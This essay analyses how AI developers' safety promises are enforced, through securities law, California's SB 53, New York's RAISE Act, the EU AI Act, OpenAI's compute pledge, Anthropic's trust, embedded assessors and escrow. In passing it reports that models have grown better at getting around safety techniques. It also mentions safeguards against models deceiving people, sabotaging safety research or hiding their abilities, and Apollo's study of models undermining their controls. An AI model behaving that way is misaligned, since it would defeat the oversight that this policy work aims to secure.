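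More specific claims are riskier for a company. After an explosion killed 29 miners at a Massey Energy coal mine in 2010, investors sued over what the company had told them about its safety record. A judge let the case go ahead in 2012, and it later settled for $265 million.

By this standard, "we are committed to responsible AI" is probably mere aspiration, while "we tested this model for biological risks before release" is a statement of fact that a court can check. A promise to pause falls between them. Investors could sue if the company never meant to keep it, or had already decided to abandon it, but not simply because the company later changed its mind.

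Anthropic took on more liability when it put statements about safety into its prospectus in October 2026. Investors who sue over an ordinary public statement normally have to prove that the company knew it was false or was reckless. But if a registration statement contains an important factual error, the company is liable to people who bought the shares even if the mistake was innocent. Federal law shields many forecasts by established public companies, but not forecasts in an initial public offering. Under a 2015 Supreme Court ruling, even an opinion in a registration statement, such as a belief that safeguards are adequate, can lead to liability if the company doesn't hold it or leaves out important facts about its basis.

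Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counted about 94 pages of risks in Anthropic's roughly 300-page S-1 filing. Anthropic warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also warned that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, so its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline".

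These warnings inform investors and also protect Anthropic. Someone who bought shares after reading that the safeguards might fail will struggle to claim they were misled when one does. The website The State of AI pointed out that the warnings could also hurt Anthropic, because a frank account of the risks gives plaintiffs' lawyers a filed document to quote. Mowshowitz thought the account was not frank enough, and that Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. If so, the version of Anthropic's commitments that carries the most legal liability is also one of the most cautious.

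Securities law is a poor way to enforce a safety promise because its damages compensate investors for money they lost on their shares. Suppose a developer secretly skips an expensive safeguard. Its profits and share price rise, so investors have no loss to sue over until the truth comes out. If a disaster reveals the truth, the damages go to shareholders rather than to the people the disaster hurt.

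### Laws that attach to safety frameworks

California, New York and the European Union have each passed a law that makes a developer's own framework enforceable, with penalties that the "morally binding" White House accord lacks. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's law is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The EU's AI Act differs in requiring developers to assess and reduce the large-scale risks of their most capable models. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice, whose safety chapter contains the relevant provisions, as GovAI notes.

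| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Duty | Publish a framework and comply with it | The same, but the framework must go into detail | Assess and reduce systemic risks; signatories of the Code must write and follow a framework |
| Changing the framework | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days | The same | Signatories record what changed and why, and send the new version to the regulator within five business days |
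| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services | European Commission, through its AI Office |

The framework duties in both state laws apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer that learned to build dangerous models with less computing power could stay below the computing threshold. California therefore requires a state agency to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

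A developer with $50 billion in revenue could be fined at most $1 million per violation in California, but up to $1.5 billion in Europe. In the earlier example, a six-month pause cost a company of that size $5 billion, so California would have to prove 5,000 violations to make skipping the pause unprofitable. California's bill originally allowed fines of up to $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lawmakers weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

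Even a small fine can matter, because it makes breaking the promise illegal. Delaware's courts hold that directors breach their duty of loyalty if they knowingly let a company break the law, even when the violation is profitable. A board therefore can't choose to ignore its framework and pay a $1 million fine, but it can change the framework first.

Neither state law does much to prevent that. A developer could relax a safeguard on Monday, release a model under the new rule on Tuesday and publish the change four weeks later. It would have to release a report alongside the model summarizing how it followed its framework, and that report might reveal the change. Anthropic's voluntary policy is stricter, since it requires the company to publish any new version of the policy by the day that version takes effect.

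Members of the public can't sue under either law. In California only the attorney general can seek penalties, and New York's law expressly creates no private right to sue, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). California does let employees who work on the most serious risks sue a developer that punishes them for reporting a danger or a violation. This protection is useful because employees are often the only people who know that a company has ignored its framework. New York dropped similar protections and a requirement for outside audits from its final law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

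Congress could also override both states' laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and the Trump administration wants a single national law to replace the state ones.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 less than six weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project said that this rating required special safeguards to keep a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

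OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the safeguards were necessary only when a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It believed the model lacked that autonomy. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report released with the model.

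Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thought the original wording was clear and that OpenAI had failed to follow its plan or update it in time. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI said it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitute measures.

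OpenAI may well have intended the interpretation it later gave. But it published that interpretation just as the stricter reading would have imposed a duty, so outsiders had little reason to trust it. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement if the company made it reasonably and in good faith. It has no such exception for failing to follow the framework, so even if OpenAI was sincere, a court would still have to decide what the framework required.

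The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating, and no public outcome has followed. The state's November lawsuit concerns later events.

OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by adding a sentence to its framework before the release and publishing its reasons within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, also suggested that the law demands little. He described it as a requirement to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", be honest about it, and change it as needed.

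### Does the law reward vague promises?

A law that punishes a company for breaking its own policy gives it a reason to write a policy that is hard to break. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that it will someday depart from a promise, and that a proven violation would cost it $100 million in fines, legal fees and lost business. If the promise is precise, a regulator could prove the violation 80 percent of the time, for an expected cost of $16 million. If it is vague, the regulator could prove it only 10 percent of the time, for an expected cost of $2 million. The developer saves $14 million by being vague. (These figures are invented.)

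Raising the penalty gives developers more reason to keep their promises vague. If a proven violation costs $1 billion, vagueness saves the developer $140 million. A larger fine makes a developer more likely to keep a precise promise it has already made, but less likely to make one. It will choose precision only if customers, employees or regulators value it enough to offset the savings from vagueness.

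Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework separate from its RSP. It said the new document would serve as its framework under SB 53 and other laws, while the RSP would "remain our voluntary safety policy". In February 2026 it removed the pause commitment from the RSP. If only the compliance framework counts under SB 53, the law did not require Anthropic to justify that change, although the company published its reasons anyway.

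Anthropic's RSP may also count as a framework under SB 53, alongside its compliance framework. The law defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for handling catastrophic risks, which describes the RSP fairly well. The attorney general could argue that a company can't exempt such a document by calling it voluntary. Even if the RSP doesn't count, SB 53 bans materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so Anthropic would take a legal risk by lying about the RSP.

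The compliance framework covers cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear threats, all of which version 3.0 of the RSP dropped. It probably covers them because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes them. The law can therefore make a developer address a danger it might otherwise leave out. But SB 53 only requires the developer to describe its "approach" to subjects such as thresholds and safeguards, and doesn't set how strict any of them must be.

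Anthropic argued when it published the compliance framework that SB 53 would ensure that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". That is true, but the law still lets a company abandon them openly. Even if the RSP had been Anthropic's legal framework, the company could have dropped its pause commitment as it did, by publishing the new text with an explanation.

There is still a good case for keeping the voluntary document separate from the legal one. If every ambitious goal became a legal duty, company lawyers would remove most of the goals, and the public would learn less about what the company thinks it should do. A modest duty that a court can enforce may also be worth more than a bold promise the company can drop. The arrangement becomes harder to defend if the company uses the voluntary document to win trust and then relies on the legal one when someone complains.

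Legislators can reduce developers' incentive to write vague frameworks by setting some of the content themselves. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the final RAISE Act, requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, a phrase that SB 53 lacks. New York's new office can also write regulations, including additional reporting requirements. The EU goes further by separately requiring developers to reduce risk, so a developer with a vague framework must still satisfy the regulator that its models are safe enough.

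## Commitments that cost something from the first day

Since nobody can be sure of enforcing a developer's promise later, the public may be better served by a promise that requires the developer to spend or give up something now. The developer then has less chance to gain goodwill from the promise and back out before acting on it. But people still need a way to check how much the developer has spent or given up, and they had none when OpenAI pledged computing power to safety research in 2023.

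### OpenAI's 20 percent

In July 2023, OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to superintelligence alignment, the problem of getting AI systems much smarter than people to do what people intend. It formed a Superalignment team led by Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike. Both men announced their departures in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team, which had about 25 people left.

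Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports that half a dozen people familiar with the team said it never got close to the promised 20 percent. OpenAI reset the team's computing budget every quarter, and its leaders routinely turned down requests for extra chips. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1 to 2 percent, according to a daily.dev summary, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

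Later in 2024, OpenAI told US senators that it was still keeping the pledge, which it said had always covered safety work across the company. OpenAI's original announcement partly supports that reading, since the company said it expected "many teams" to contribute. But it promised the computing power for superintelligence alignment, which is much narrower than safety work in general, and called the new team its main research bet on that problem.

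It was clearer than many people realized what the 20 percent was a share of. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an interview from the month of the announcement, Leike described it as the computing power "secured so far", so OpenAI had promised a fifth of a fixed stock, not of whatever it might own later. If its computing power tripled every year, a fifth of the 2023 stock would be 0.7 percent of the total three years later.

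The schedule was much less clear. One person told Kahn that the team never learned whether it would get 20 percent every year, 5 percent every year, or very little until the fourth year. The table shows what each schedule would mean if OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips (an invented number) by July 2023. A chip-year is the use of one chip for a year.

| Interpretation | Chips in the first year | Chip-years over four years |
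|---|---|---|
| 20 percent every year | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| 5 percent every year | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| 2 percent for three years, then 14 percent | 2,000 | 20,000 |

A team with 2,000 chips would have been 18,000 short under the first interpretation and fully supplied under the last. The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still say it has time. Because the promise had no schedule, the company could put off a cost it was supposed to bear at once.

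The pledge also named no auditor. The public learned of the shortfall from people who spoke anonymously, some because they feared losing their jobs or stock. OpenAI's exit agreements at the time let it take back the vested stock of former employees who criticized it. Altman said he hadn't known about that provision, that OpenAI had never used it, and that the company was changing its paperwork.

Most of these gaps would have been easy to fill. A company already tracks which teams use its chips, so OpenAI could have promised a specific number of chip-hours each quarter, listed the kinds of project that counted, and paid an accounting firm to publish the total. Outsiders would then have seen any shortfall within months. OpenAI's pledge failed for lack of measurement, even though computing power is far easier to measure than a model's ability to help build a weapon.

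### Who can overrule Anthropic's trust

A company can also hand over some control before it knows which decisions will be expensive. Anthropic did this with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has five trustees with no financial interest in the company (Anthropic, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*). The trustees hold a special class of stock, Class T, that lets them choose directors. The number they could choose was to rise gradually (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023).

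According to the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026, the Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the board, which gives it real but indirect power over safety policy. The trustees could not forbid the board to drop a safeguard, but they could replace most of the directors. To stop the change, they would have to learn of it in time and be willing to remove people they had chosen.

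The founders have voting power separate from the Trust's. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Anthropic's filing created five classes of common stock and put only one up for sale. A company owned by the seven cofounders holds the single Class F share, which carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. Like the Trust's stock, the Class F share carries no claim on profits.

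On a board of nine, for example, the Trust would choose at least five directors and the founders could choose the rest. Delaware law normally requires both the board and the stockholders to approve a merger, so neither side could sell the company without the other.

But the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees side with them, according to Mowshowitz. Employees have their own class of stock, which carries votes only on certain matters. An earlier charter let either 75 percent of the founders' voting stock or 85 percent of all voting power change the Trust, according to Longterm Wiki. Outside investors now have less than half of the general vote, so they can't outvote the founders in it.

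The Trust therefore protects Anthropic well against investors who want it to put profit first, but less well against the founders and staff changing their minds together. That could happen if the trustees tried to impose a long pause, because founders and employees would all lose money. Needing employees' support is still a useful check, since many joined because of the company's mission and might refuse to help dismantle the Trust.

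Anthropic's old promises could become more credible as its founders leave, although founders' departures usually make a company's promises less credible. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run the company once enough of the founders have gone. He also thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, so the trustees might not use their greater power to slow a dangerous project.

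The Trust's reliability also depends on who can make the trustees do their job. The 2023 trust agreement gave that right to the company and to groups of large, long-standing stockholders. A pause would cost both money, so they are unlikely to sue the trustees for being too lenient.

### OpenAI's outside assessors

A developer can also give something up early by letting outsiders watch its work. On September 12, 2026, after Anthropic had promised to bring in independent evaluators, Altman pledged that OpenAI would give such evaluators "employee-like access". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that ten days later OpenAI published principles for the evaluators' work, which include time for the company to fix problems before anyone publishes them.

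The first agreements came on November 16. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four groups: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought this looked more like contract work than independent assessment.

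Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff get six weeks at OpenAI from early December to examine how well the company tests its models for deception and similar behavior. They can use at least one unreleased model and read models' unedited reasoning. OpenAI approves the staff in advance and decides on any request for more access. Transluce accepts computing power, equipment and workspace from OpenAI, but no other payment.

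Transluce controls what its report says, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information. Transluce also may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap, because a company may use a dangerous model for months before releasing it. The full findings still go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can stop a release.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project in which six people will work inside OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may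 disclose the refusal.

Contact with employees has other limits. Assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone who approaches them and whom the company hasn't approved in advance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two groups seemed able to talk to staff at all. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

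Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomed the program because nobody had forced OpenAI to start it, but noted that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. OpenAI went from "employee-like access" to something much narrower in about two months. Altman's phrase had no agreed meaning, so OpenAI could define it when it wrote the contracts.

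By December 4 Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, was complaining publicly that OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*. Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion. The complaint shows the value of letting assessors talk about their own working conditions. Outsiders learned of this problem within three weeks, but took ten months to learn about the missing computing power.

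METR had a similar right at Anthropic, so the public knows how much the company removed from its November report. Under such a right, a company that refuses access or removes evidence has to accept that the public will hear about it. Readers can't assume the worst each time, because the reason may be innocent, but they can lower their confidence in a report when they know how much its authors were not allowed to see or publish.

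Transluce's account of the terms doesn't mention whether OpenAI can end the pilot early. OpenAI would have little need to, because the work lasts six weeks and OpenAI can decline to invite Transluce back. The two intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. Even an unpaid assessor may soften a report if it hopes to return. A multi-year contract that guaranteed a minimum level of access and let the Foundation's safety committee decide on renewal would reduce that pressure.

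### Money that is already out of reach

OpenAI could fall short of its computing pledge in any quarter, and it can let outside access lapse when a pilot ends. But once it has completed a gift, it doesn't have to do anything more to keep its word.

The simplest method is an *irrevocable trust*. The company transfers shares to independent trustees, who must use them for a stated purpose and cannot give them back. Anthropic has not done this with its Public Benefit Fund, which it still owns. The OpenAI Foundation owns its stake in OpenAI, but most of the Foundation's directors also help run the company. A trustee with no connection to the company would be much less likely to accept a bad exchange.

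Safety promises need another method, because a company can't hand over a pause in advance. It can place money in *escrow*, where a bank or other third party holds it until someone determines whether the company has kept its promise. If it has, the company gets the money back, and otherwise the money goes to a charity. Buyers and sellers of companies often put part of the purchase price in escrow. The arrangement also means that a company that disputes the decision is the one that has to sue to recover its money.

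Let F be the amount in escrow and q the chance that the company loses it after failing to comply. C is still the cost of complying, and A is what the company would lose in trust by amending its promise instead. The company complies when

C ≤ A + qF

In the earlier example, a six-month pause cost a company with $50 billion in revenue $5 billion. If amending the promise would cost it $1 billion in trust and give it an even chance of losing its deposit, the deposit must be at least $8 billion to make amending as expensive as pausing. That is large but not impossible, since Mowshowitz calculated from Anthropic's prospectus that the company had $131 billion on hand, and $8 billion would be about 6 percent of that. If the deposit earned 4 percent a year and the company could have earned 15 percent by investing it in the business, tying up the money would cost $880 million a year.

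The escrow contract has to include the promise as it was worded on the day of the deposit. If the contract instead requires the company to follow "its safety policy", the company can weaken the policy and still get its deposit back. The contract also has to name someone able to judge compliance, since a bank can't tell whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. An outside assessor could judge this, but would need far better access than OpenAI has given Apollo.

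A fixed deposit, like other penalties, becomes a weaker deterrent as a company grows more successful. If revenue doubles to $100 billion, the pause would cost $10 billion, and the deposit would have to be $18 billion to remain effective. A company could deposit shares instead of cash, so that the penalty rises with the company's value.

American courts might also refuse to enforce the forfeiture, because they generally reject contract terms meant to punish a breach rather than compensate for it. They are more willing to accept a fixed sum when the harm is real but hard to calculate. The harm from an unsafe AI model fits that description fairly well, but the company's lawyers would point out that the charity receiving the money is not the victim.

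### A tenth of the profits or a twentieth of the shares

Money promises allow a more direct comparison. Take a company worth $1.6 trillion that is choosing between two ways to share its success. It could promise a charity 10 percent of its annual profits above $500 billion, or it could immediately transfer 5 percent of its shares to an irrevocable trust. The table values both the company and the yearly payments at 20 times their annual amount, and ignores taxes and discounting. (These figures are invented.)

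| Future | Chance | Annual profit | Company value | Promise, if kept | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disappointment | 80% | $15 billion | $300 billion | Nothing | $15 billion |
| Moderate success | 18% | $100 billion | $2 trillion | Nothing | $100 billion |
| Enormous success | 2% | $2.5 trillion | $50 trillion | $4 trillion | $2.5 trillion |
| Expected value | | | $1.6 trillion | $80 billion | $80 billion |

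Both options have an expected cost of $80 billion at signing. With the shares, the owners bear that cost the same day, because their stake falls from 100 to 95 percent of the company. The promise leaves their stake unchanged, but the share price should still fall by 5 percent if investors fully believe it. A fall of only 1 percent would suggest that investors expected the company to pay about a fifth of what it had promised. This estimate would be very rough, because a listed company's shares often move by 1 percent in a day for other reasons.

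If the company is moderately successful, the charity gets nothing from the promise, while the trust has $100 billion. If the company is enormously successful, the promise is worth $1.5 trillion more than the shares, but only if the company pays. Even a charity that cared only about that outcome should prefer the shares if it thought the chance of payment was below 62.5 percent. Across all three futures, the shares have the higher expected value if there is any doubt about payment.

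Renegotiation could erase the promise's advantage even if the company pays something. A charity that gave itself a 60 percent chance of winning in court might settle for 60 percent of the debt, or $2.4 trillion, which is slightly less than the shares would be worth. The company could also ask the trust to sell its shares back cheaply, but the trustees could keep them simply by refusing, whereas the charity would have to sue to collect the debt.

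Dilution is the main risk for the shares. If the company increased its share count by 3 percent a year to pay staff, the trust's 5 percent would fall to about 3.7 percent after ten years. In the enormous success case, that stake would be worth roughly $1.9 trillion, and the promise would be the better choice if it had more than about a 47 percent chance of being paid. This overstates the loss, because the staff's work presumably makes the company more valuable. Issuing shares doesn't dilute a claim on profits, but the company can reduce the claim's value by spending more before it reports a profit.

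The trust could also sell some of its shares and spend the money before anyone knows how AI will turn out. A charity holding the promise would have money to spend that early only if it found a buyer for its claim, which has a 98 percent chance of paying nothing.

### What an early payment gives up

The example also shows why a company might reasonably prefer the promise. Of the $80 billion in expected value from the shares, $30 billion comes from futures in which there is no windfall. If the purpose is to support people whose jobs AI has replaced, much of that $30 billion would arrive when few people need it. The promise pays out only if there is a windfall, so it provides 60 percent more in those futures for the same expected cost.

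Safety money spent early can also go toward risks that later seem less important. If Anthropic had immediately built every safeguard in its first policy, from 2023, it would have spent some of the money on safeguards for models that show early signs of being able to copy themselves, a danger it later judged less urgent. Waiting until a model showed those signs let Anthropic learn this before spending the money.

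A company that commits early also has to guess what will be useful. OpenAI pledged a fixed amount of computing power to a team that had about 25 people at the end. If the team had needed more researchers or better ideas instead of more chips, keeping the promise exactly would have left hardware idle. A trust that must spend its money on retraining workers could have the same problem in 2040 if the workers mostly need an income. Giving trustees a broad purpose helps, but makes it harder to show that they have misused the money.

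Commitments that take effect immediately are hardest on a developer in a close race. A company that diverts a fifth of its chips to alignment research immediately loses ground to rivals that divert none, and diverting the same chips two years later might reduce its lead less. Investors may accept a conditional promise because they doubt the condition will ever be met, but they will notice an immediate transfer of $80 billion in shares. A developer can usually afford to give away much less now than it could promise from future profits it may never make.
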